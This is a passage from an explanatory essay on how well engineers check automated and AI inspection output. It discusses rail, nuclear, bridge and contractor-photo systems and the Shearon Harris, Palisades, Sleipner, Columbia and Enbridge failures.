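Manual inspection also missed defects, and it put workers in danger. Evans cites the deaths of track workers at Margam in 2019, Roade in 2020 and Surbiton in 2021 as a reason to get people off the line. Inspectors increasingly work at night, when no trains are running, and Network Rail's *Visual Track Inspection* (2019) reports that poor light and shadows from lamps make defects significantly harder to see. A fair comparison is therefore between a camera train and an inspector working by lamplight at night. *Visual Track Inspection* also warns that automated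 visual inspection alone can produce too many reports at the sensitivity the company wants, a problem the clamp model later addressed.

### A snake, and the defects that nobody counts

Passenger trains now carry similar equipment. The train operator LNER has cameras under two of its trains and roof-mounted devices on nine that monitor the overhead power lines. In July 2026 its monitoring system mistook a snake for a track defect (Railway PRO, *AI mistook a snake for a rail defect*). Somebody evidently looked at the picture and recognised the snake. The false alarm was harmless, but it does not show how many real defects the system misses.

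LNER's *Keeping customers moving* (2026) credits the roof equipment with helping to remove 19 overhead-line defects in 12 months that "may have otherwise gone unseen". Network Rail's engineers believe these would have caused at least four serious failures, each with more than 4,000 minutes of delay. LNER therefore claims to have avoided 11 days of delay. The defects were real, but the 11 days depend on the engineers' judgement of what the defects would have caused. Network Rail's *GBR Anglia in action* (2026) makes a similar claim for trains in eastern England, saying that the equipment helped to prevent 15 incidents and saved an estimated 22,000 minutes.

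In both cases the reports go to Network Rail's engineers, who decide on the repair. Neither company has published how many reports the engineers rejected or how many faults the equipment missed. LNER could gradually build a record of what its software and reviewers missed by checking earlier pictures whenever a driver or repair crew found a fault. In January 2026, for example, a driver reported a track defect in Cambridgeshire that caused more than 10,000 minutes of delay. LNER mentions the defect to show how much disruption a fault can cause, then describes a minor fault near Retford that its cameras caught a week later. It doesn't mention whether a camera train had passed the Cambridgeshire defect before the driver reported it.

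### American railways that may inspect less often

In the United States, the reviewer's role is a condition for reducing other inspections. Freight railways asked to cut visual inspections on busy track from twice a week to twice a month and to compensate by automatically measuring the track's geometry, such as the distance between the rails. In December 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) allowed them to reduce visual inspections to once a week, provided they measure the track's geometry at least monthly.

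A trained and qualified person must review all the measurements. Each reading outside the limits counts as a defect unless the reviewer finds that it is an error, such as a jump in the measured distance between the rails that can occur at a frog, the piece of track where two rails cross. Someone must then measure each remaining defect on the track. The reviewer will therefore soon learn of any reading wrongly accepted as a defect, but no one has to check the rejected readings on the track.

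Other conditions could affect the reviewer's judgement. If a group of lines has more than two confirmed defects per 100 miles measured, the railway must go back to inspecting those lines twice a week until the rate falls. This is a sensible safeguard, but it means that each reading the reviewer rejects helps the railway keep its reduced schedule. The railway has 24 hours to protect trains from an ordinary defect, starting only when the reviewer has validated the data, so a slow review delays the response. The regulator requires a prompt review but doesn't set a deadline in hours.

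The conditions also create much better records than the British announcements. Each month the railways must report every defect, whether a machine or a person found it, and the measurement taken on the spot. They must also report all derailments, with an analysis of those that the track caused. The Federal Railroad Administration will publish the reports with its own analysis. If an inspector finds a geometry defect a day after the machine has passed, the machine probably missed it.

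There is little to analyse yet. *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*, an opinion column in FreightWaves, gave 1 July 2026 as the starting date for CSX, one of the largest freight railways. *Norfolk Southern* (2026), in the Altoona Mirror, reports the track workers' union as saying that Norfolk Southern's permission for the line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, dates from 2 August. Four trains have derailed near the town this year, two of them after that date. But Norfolk Southern told the newspaper that it had kept all its visual inspections in the region, so these derailments are not evidence about the effect of fewer inspections.

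The railways' trade association, quoted in the FreightWaves column, credits automated inspection with reducing geometry defects by 90% in some cases. The union told its members that the technology can detect only 26% of track-related defects and that the other 74% need a human inspector. Both could be right, because the machines measure track geometry while the union counts all track defects. A train could derail on a worn switch even if the track's geometry were almost perfect. The useful figure would be how many of the defects inspectors found on their second weekly visit would have become dangerous before the next visit.

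Earlier trials leave open whether railways can safely reduce human inspections. The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* reports the railways' claim that safety improved in tests by BNSF and Norfolk Southern with only two human inspections a month. The regulator concluded more cautiously from the full set of trials that the measuring equipment had "potential safety benefits". It noted that several railways never reduced their visual inspections below the legal minimum during the trials, so their results can't show what happens when inspectors come less often.

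### Steam generators, bridges and field work

Automated analysis of steam-generator tubes is the oldest of these uses. It usually provides one of two readings, and a resolution analyst settles disagreements between them. Elen and colleagues describe it as support for human inspectors and give no figures for its performance in service.

Independent readings, unlike a filter, allow a plant to estimate how many flaws both readers missed. Suppose the software finds 19 flaws, the analyst finds 16, and 15 of these are the same. The software found 15 of the analyst's 16 flaws, or 94%. If it found the same share of all flaws, there are about 20 in total. The two readers found 20 between them, so probably few remain. The estimate needs only records that the plant already keeps, but it is too low if both readers tend to miss the same flaws.

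In Seoul, workers traditionally go up to the underside of a bridge, hit the concrete with a hammer and listen for places where it may be coming loose. The city's facilities corporation has developed a device that strikes the concrete from the ground, and an AI model judges the sound. The corporation reports in The Korea Times' *Seoul turns to AI to spot falling concrete risks on bridges, overpasses* that results at 106 of 107 measured points on two bridges matched those of a conventional detailed inspection. Inspectors operate the device and can concentrate on the sections it marks. The article doesn't describe anyone confirming those marks or rechecking places the model judged to be intact.

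The 99% is a rate of agreement with the hammer inspection. If only a few of the 107 points were damaged, a device that always reported sound concrete could also have scored well, like the Oak Ridge model. The hammer inspection is also an imperfect standard because its results vary with the worker's experience, which is the corporation's reason for replacing it. If both methods overlooked the same loose piece, that would count as agreement. Opening up the concrete at a few points, including some that both methods had passed, would be a much harder test. The corporation plans to make the device lighter before introducing it more widely.

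Service Stream, an Australian engineering contractor, uses AI to check photographs that prove its subcontractors have finished a job, such as laying a pipe. The company receives more than a million images a month. According to iTnews, Simon Fisher, the company's head of data and AI, told a conference that the system was 94–95% accurate on average and took half as long as a human review. He didn't specify who confirms the results or whether anyone later checks for bad work that the system approved.

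That second question matters most here because an early version approved work without sufficient evidence. Fisher called these errors false positives. For an inspector they would be missed defects, so reading "false positive" as a harmless false alarm would understate the risk.

The company improved the system partly by changing what it counted as correct. At first the model followed the formal documents, which list every criterion a job must meet. The developers then found that experienced analysts skipped some criteria when other pictures made them unnecessary, and rewrote the model's instructions to match. This probably removed many pointless objections, but the 94–95% figure may therefore measure agreement with the analysts' habits. If the analysts had been skipping a criterion that mattered, the model would skip it too and be scored as correct.

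### How often engineers overrule the software

Very few organisations that use these systems publish how often reviewers reject a flag and how long they take, though they easily could. The nearest substitutes are figures for how many flags were false.

| Flags | Number | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Box on nuclear weld mock-ups | About 84 | About 56% |
| Places where the two fast Strathclyde models disagreed | 14 | 79% |
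| Suspect rail clamps in Britain before the new model | Over 130,000 a year | Nearly 50% |

Only the rail figure comes from a system in daily use, and it isn't quite an override rate. The Office of Rail and Road says false reports send people to the track unnecessarily, which suggests that examiners had accepted at least some of them.

An override rate would be hard to interpret without a record of whether the software or the examiner was right. Before the new clamp model, an examiner who judged every report correctly would have rejected half of them. After it, the same examiner would reject between 2% and 5%. An examiner who had stopped checking would reject none, and over a morning of 50 reports the two examiners might be impossible to tell apart. A falling override rate can therefore mean better software, less careful reviewers or both.

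Service Stream itself reports a 50% saving in review time. Tunukovic and colleagues cite an older set of tools for carbon-fibre parts that cut analysis time by 70% while an operator still selected the areas to examine. Neither figure includes how many errors the reviewers caught in the time that remained.

Surveys of engineers who check AI output in their daily work are even rarer. The regulator's review of the clamp model relied on one manager's account, and the information about Service Stream comes from an executive's conference talk. Managers and executives can explain what the system was meant to achieve, but the examiners know how often they approve a report without enlarging the picture, and they would probably admit it only in an anonymous survey.

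### The case for removing the reviewer

Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the US Department of Transportation, argued in May 2026 that for some uses there is no option "but for the human to get out of the loop", because the human will otherwise always be the limiting factor. His example, reported in FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*, was the agency that oversees trucking. The agency handles about 500,000 inspections a year in an industry with around seven million drivers, and it believes many fraudulent companies escape inspection. AI agents could request documents from companies and take over other low-risk tasks.

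If staff can examine only a fraction of the cases, requiring a person to approve every step leaves the rest unexamined. A mediocre automatic check of those cases may be safer than none, just as inspecting a line by camera train every four weeks is better than relying on an inspector who can't get access to it. This is a better argument for automatic checks than the usual one about saving money.

Officials from other departments disagreed at the same event. Melody Bell of the Department of Energy said her department would "never take the human being out of the equation", and Tiffany Swygert of the agency that runs Medicare said its work was too complex to replace people. Neither official addressed the cases that nobody has time to examine. Complexity is a reason to have people make complex decisions, but not simple ones such as whether to ask a trucking company for its insurance certificate.

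Saini accepted that the government has to be able to explain its decisions, and proposed handing over only "benign" ones. It is hard to decide which those are. Requesting a company's documents and deciding that they are in order are both small steps in the same procedure, and an agent could take either in a second. A mistaken request takes up an hour of the company's time and someone can withdraw it, but a mistaken decision that the documents are in order may end the matter and leave an unsafe operator on the road without anyone having looked.

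Speed is the main aim in another part of the same department. *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), a ProPublica investigation published in Salon, reports that the department plans to draft safety regulations with Google's Gemini. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we want good enough". He wanted rules to take no more than 30 days to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for review by the White House's regulatory office. People would still read the drafts, so a human would remain in the loop, but some staff were alarmed because the department's rules cover gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals, among other things.

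The rail regulator, which is also part of the department, sets a different limit. Its conditions allow a machine to find a defect, but only a qualified person may decide that the machine was wrong. An inspection department could keep that rule and still go further in Saini's direction by letting software order a second scan of a suspicious weld without human approval. If the software is mistaken, the plant loses an hour of scanning. An engineer would still have to close the flag, because nobody might look at the weld again for years afterwards.

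## Accidents and missed defects where engineers had the output in front of them

After an accident, investigators can compare what engineers saw on the screen or page with what was there. The well-documented cases mostly involve ordinary software or recorded measurements, not AI. They are still relevant because the engineers, like someone checking an AI system, had to judge what a machine had produced.

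### Two analysts and a missed crack

In spring 2012, a contractor inspected the tubes, or nozzles, that pass through the steel lid of the reactor at Shearon Harris, a nuclear plant in North Carolina. A motorised ultrasonic probe scanned each nozzle, and analysts read the recordings afterwards. They found flaws in four nozzles, which the plant repaired. A year later, while preparing for its next outage, the plant had EPRI reread the recordings. EPRI found a crack 0.26 inches (6.6 mm) long in a fifth nozzle, and the plant shut down to repair it. The crack hadn't leaked, and a new scan showed that it extended about a quarter of the way through the wall.

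In interviews described in NRC's *Shearon Harris Nuclear Plant* (2013), senior examiners from the contractor, the plant's owner and EPRI all confirmed that the crack was visible in the 2012 data and said a qualified analyst should have found it. They already knew about the crack, which made it easier to see, but EPRI's reviewers had found it during a general rereading without knowing it was there.

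At least two qualified analysts reviewed all the data in 2012. Neither the contract nor the engineering code required them to work independently. The owner's investigation found no hard evidence that they had shared their conclusions, but they had worked close together and gave inconsistent accounts of whether their readings were independent. The plant's own staff checked that the paperwork was complete and the scans covered the required area. They didn't judge the signals, so their check could not have caught a crack the analysts had missed.

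The analysts worked in a cramped, noisy space. One had gone 24 days without a day off and the other 17, which both regarded as normal for an outage. The owner investigated and named time pressure or its own inadequate oversight as the likely cause. Fatigue is a plausible contributor, but the other four flawed nozzles were found in the same examination.

For the 2013 inspection, the owner used two teams from the contractor, one from EPRI and one of its own. The four teams worked separately and compared results only at the end. Between them they used several different procedures, so a weakness in one was less likely to affect every reading.

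### Seven examinations of the same cracks

In November 2018, workers at the Palisades plant in Michigan inspected the top of the reactor lid by eye and found dried boric acid beside nozzle 25. Boric acid is dissolved in the reactor's coolant, so the deposit suggested a leak. A contractor had just scanned the nozzle with ultrasound and reported no flaw. When NRC inspectors asked about the scan, the contractor's analysts reread it and found a 1.4-inch (36 mm) long crack that went through the wall. After training on what such cracks look like, they reread the other scans and identified suspect nozzles. Further tests and an outside review confirmed cracks in two more nozzles.

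The contractor had examined the nozzles seven times since 2007 and misinterpreted the signals every time, according to NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant, Unit 1—Integrated Inspection Report 05000255/2019002* (2019). An earlier NRC inspection report (2019) notes that the crack in nozzle 33 was present in the data from every outage since 2007.

At nozzle 25, the analysts had seen the signal but attributed it to the nozzle's shape. They had all passed tests on cracks that start at the inner surface, as these did. But the contractor's staff had not seen one in a plant since about 2002, and they concentrated on the outer surface. They also compared each scan only with the previous one, which hid how much the crack had grown over the years.

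The engineer in the invented inspection example misses one defect in five. If seven such engineers read the data independently, all seven would miss a particular crack about once in 78,000 times. The seven examinations at Palisades differed mainly in that they weren't independent, since each analyst could see that the previous one had judged the signal harmless. The cracks were also smaller and harder to see in the early years.

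The contractor's procedure required its analysts to work independently of each other, but the owner's inspection staff had not rigorously enforced this. They also had not formally reviewed the Shearon Harris case from five years earlier. The owner also blamed the decision to stop using a second technique, based on electric currents. The NRC inspectors didn't accept that explanation, because the ultrasonic method had passed qualification for cracks of this kind.

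The visual inspection revealed the leak through a deposit on the lid, which could be seen without interpreting an ultrasonic signal. But the deposit could form only after the crack had gone through the wall. The NRC rated the safety significance as very low at both plants, although it noted that continued leakage at Palisades could have corroded the lid and raised the risk of losing coolant.

### What the analysts have to do

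Sanquist and Harrison of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory studied both cases for the NRC. In *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* (2021), they broke the work into its separate tasks. An examiner who moves a probe by hand interprets the signal at the same time and can go back over a suspicious place. With a motorised scan, technicians collect the data first and an analyst studies it later in several linked views. The analyst has to:

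- verify the calibration
- narrow the display to one region at a time and compare the echoes from different angles
- classify each signal as a flaw or as a reflection from the part's shape
- measure the flaws
- record the harmless signals in enough detail to help the next examiner

The Palisades analysts misclassified the signals. Later analysts could then repeat the mistake, because the record of harmless signals shows what each signal is as well as where to expect it. An analyst could avoid this by classifying the new signals before opening the old report, then comparing the scan with several earlier ones to see whether anything has grown.

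Some errors happen before an analyst sees any data. One of the seven examiners Sanquist and Harrison interviewed had known crews to set up the scanner to scan a weld backwards. Technicians had also entered the wrong probe angle, which some systems don't make obvious. If the probe loses contact with the metal, a crack may not appear in the recording, and a second analyst reading the same recording can't find it either.

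Two of the interviewees had never felt specifically pressured for time, but another described plant managers standing outside the door and asking every five minutes whether the work was finished. The examiner said that an analyst in that situation who is unsure about a signal may notice that nobody reported it last time and decide that it is nothing. Both plants missed cracks during reactor lid inspections, which tend to attract more attention from the owner because they can delay the restart.

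Only one of the interviewees' 184 coded comments was about cognitive factors such as bias. Sanquist and Harrison think this is because people are generally unaware of their own biases, so it takes an independent reviewer to reveal them. They recommend that two analysts read the data without seeing each other's results, as one of the inspection companies already did routinely.

Their recommendation relies mostly on research into medical images, because they found no studies of people analysing this kind of ultrasonic data. In one study of radiologists' errors, 42% were abnormalities the reader hadn't seen, and 6% came from relying too much on an earlier report. Hiding the earlier report would address only the smaller group. A second reader who also doesn't see the report could help with both.

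### The wall that the software didn't select

Sleipner A was a Norwegian gas platform designed to stand on a hollow concrete base 110 metres high. In August 1991, its builders were lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger for a test when a wall failed. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank in about 18 minutes. Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS*, written for the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, reports that all 22 people on board escaped unhurt. The total loss was about $700 million.

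The base of the Sleipner structure was a cluster of large cells with small triangular spaces between them. Seawater filled these spaces and pressed outwards on their walls, producing a large shear force where each wall met its supports. The designers had calculated the forces with a finite-element model that divided the base into 23,000 pieces. *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), from the trade magazine Oil & Gas Journal, reports that Statoil, the field's operator, found that the model's shear forces were only 53% of the correct values where the wall failed.

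The design procedure also overestimated the wall's strength. The design firm hired engineers at the University of Toronto to study the failure, and *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) summarises their work. The wall had to carry 70 metres of water with a safety factor of 1.5, so it should not have failed below 105 metres. The formulas in the Norwegian design code predicted that it would fail at 120 metres, but it failed at about 65.

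Engineers could check critical places by hand, but the software identified those places, so in effect it acted as a filter. It tested several thousand locations under several hundred combinations of loads. It did not identify the wall ends of the triangular spaces as critical, because the model had understated the force there and the design procedure had overstated the strength.

They could have found the shear force without the model. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from the engineering-simulation association, shows how. Water presses evenly across the wall, so by symmetry each end carries half the load. If *p* is the pressure and *L* is the distance between the supports, the shear force at each end, per metre of wall height, is

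*V* = *pL*/2

In the exercise's simplified wall, *L* is 5 metres. Seawater 70 metres deep exerts a pressure of about 700 kilonewtons per square metre, so each end must carry about 1,750 kilonewtons for every metre of height. A model that gave 53% of this would show about 930 kilonewtons. The Sleipner designers apparently didn't make this calculation, which takes a few minutes and doesn't require the engineer to know how stiff the wall is.

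A finite-element model can give both a correct and an incorrect value for the same force. When NAFEMS modelled the simplified wall, the forces at the points where the model's pieces join gave the correct shear force even with the coarsest mesh. Engineers often calculate shear force from the stresses inside the pieces instead. On coarse meshes, this method could give a shear force in the wrong direction, and on the finest mesh the result still varied by about 20% depending on which side of the section the engineer used. An engineer who checks a model therefore needs to know how the program calculated each value.

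The hand calculation alone wouldn't have made the wall safe. Statoil's investigators concluded that the design would have been wrong even with correct forces, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis. The code's formulas also overestimated strength. If their figure of 120 metres assumes the correct shear force, the wall would still have appeared to meet the 105-metre requirement. But an engineer who found that the model was wrong by almost half would have had good reason to question its other results.

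Collins and colleagues note that the project's expensive quality-assurance procedures missed the errors. According to OGJ, Statoil found that the builder's internal controls should have caught them. Statoil also found few independent evaluations of the model's results and too little control over the separate steps of the computer-based design. Reviewers can confirm that each step took place without checking whether the force at one wall is plausible.

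The Toronto team's own program, which drew on years of tests on reinforced concrete, predicted failure at 62 metres on its first run, very close to the real figure. The case therefore doesn't show that hand methods are always better than software. Repairing the original software would have taken too long, so engineers designed the replacement base with slide-rule-era methods. By the time new computer results arrived, they had finished the design and most of the base was standing. The new base had larger safety margins and much more steel.

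*Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (Ivar, 1997) calls for better teaching of structural mechanics and for commercial software that automatically warns users about the risk of errors. Such warnings would help when a mesh is too coarse, but programmers can only write them for problems they have foreseen.

### A warning that engineers explained away

The engineers who assessed damage to the space shuttle Columbia made the opposite mistake. Insulating foam hit the left wing during the launch on 16 January 2003. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate how deeply the foam could have cut into the wing's heat-protection tiles. The predicted depth was greater than the tile's thickness, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath during re-entry.

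The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report gives two reasons why the engineers discounted this result. Crater had predicted deeper damage than occurred in tests with small projectiles, and it did not account for the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. Both points were correct, but the test projectiles had a volume of only about 3 cubic inches, and the foam was hundreds of times larger. Crater's overestimates for small fragments were therefore very weak evidence that it would also overestimate the damage from a piece that size.

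Crater's prediction was a good reason to inspect the wing, but it didn't prove that the wing was damaged. The fatal hole was in the wing's leading edge, which was made of a different material from the tiles. Military telescopes or satellites might have provided an independent check by photographing the wing in orbit. Engineers asked for pictures, but managers did not pursue the requests, partly because nobody had established that the pictures were mandatory. Without the pictures, the engineers could hardly prove that the damage was serious.

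Columbia broke up on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. That July, investigators fired a piece of foam at a leading-edge panel and made a hole about 40 cm across.

The engineers had reasons to doubt Crater, but those reasons supported getting better evidence, not assuming that the wing was sound.

### A cluster of cracks with the wrong label

On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge broke near Marshall, Michigan, and spilled more than 800,000 gallons. Five years earlier, an ultrasonic tool sent through the pipe had recorded six defects in the section that broke. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in its 2012 report that the inspection contractor had misclassified them as crack-like features instead of a crack field, meaning a cluster of cracks, so Enbridge didn't assess them as a cluster.

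Enbridge's engineers calculated the pressure at which each defect would fail and decided that none needed excavation. The Board found that the company's method allowed too small a safety margin, used an inappropriate wall thickness, and did not account for the tool's measurement error or the effect of corrosion on the measured crack depth. A second engineer who repeated the calculation with the same inputs would have reached the same answer.

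Digging up the pipe would have provided an independent check. But the company chose where to dig using the contractor's classification and its own calculation, so the errors that made the pipe look safe also meant that nobody dug it up. Sleipner's designers had the same problem. In both cases, a few checks at places chosen without the software would have given engineers some chance of finding the error.

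People had accepted a false reassurance about this pipeline for five years. When the pipe broke, the control room received correct alarms, but staff attributed them to a pocket of vapour in the oil, which can trigger similar alarms, and restarted the pumps twice. Most of the oil escaped during those restarts. Staff accepted that the line had broken only after a gas company employee called, more than 17 hours after the break.

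### How often checking works

These cases can't show how often an engineer's check succeeds, because investigators rarely write about successes. If a designer at another firm noticed that a shear force was half what it should be, the firm probably corrected the model, so there was no accident to report.

The nuclear cases provide small counts because analysts later reread all the nozzles. The first reading had found four of five flawed nozzles at Shearon Harris and none of three at Palisades in 2018. The combined count is four of eight, but 50% is not a reliable general detection rate, since both plants are included only because somebody discovered a mistake. In the Shearon Harris report, the NRC inspectors stated that existing rules had led to the discovery of the "vast majority" of flaws. They may be right, but they gave no figures, and any such tally would omit flaws that nobody has noticed.

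Failures are also weak evidence about causes. The Shearon Harris analysts described their long run of working days as typical. If so, many other analysts have worked in the same conditions without a known miss. To estimate the effect of fatigue, a researcher would need to compare the miss rates of tired and rested analysts, including analysts whose work was never investigated.

A planned rereading revealed the missed crack at Shearon Harris, and regulators could use the same method to measure how often checking works. They could select old recordings at random from many plants and give them to analysts who haven't seen the original reports. Comparing the two readings would reveal flaws the first analysts caught and flaws they missed. The sample should also include some recordings of test pieces with known cracks, in case both readers miss the same flaw. Structural engineers could similarly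 choose random points in approved designs and recalculate the forces there by hand.
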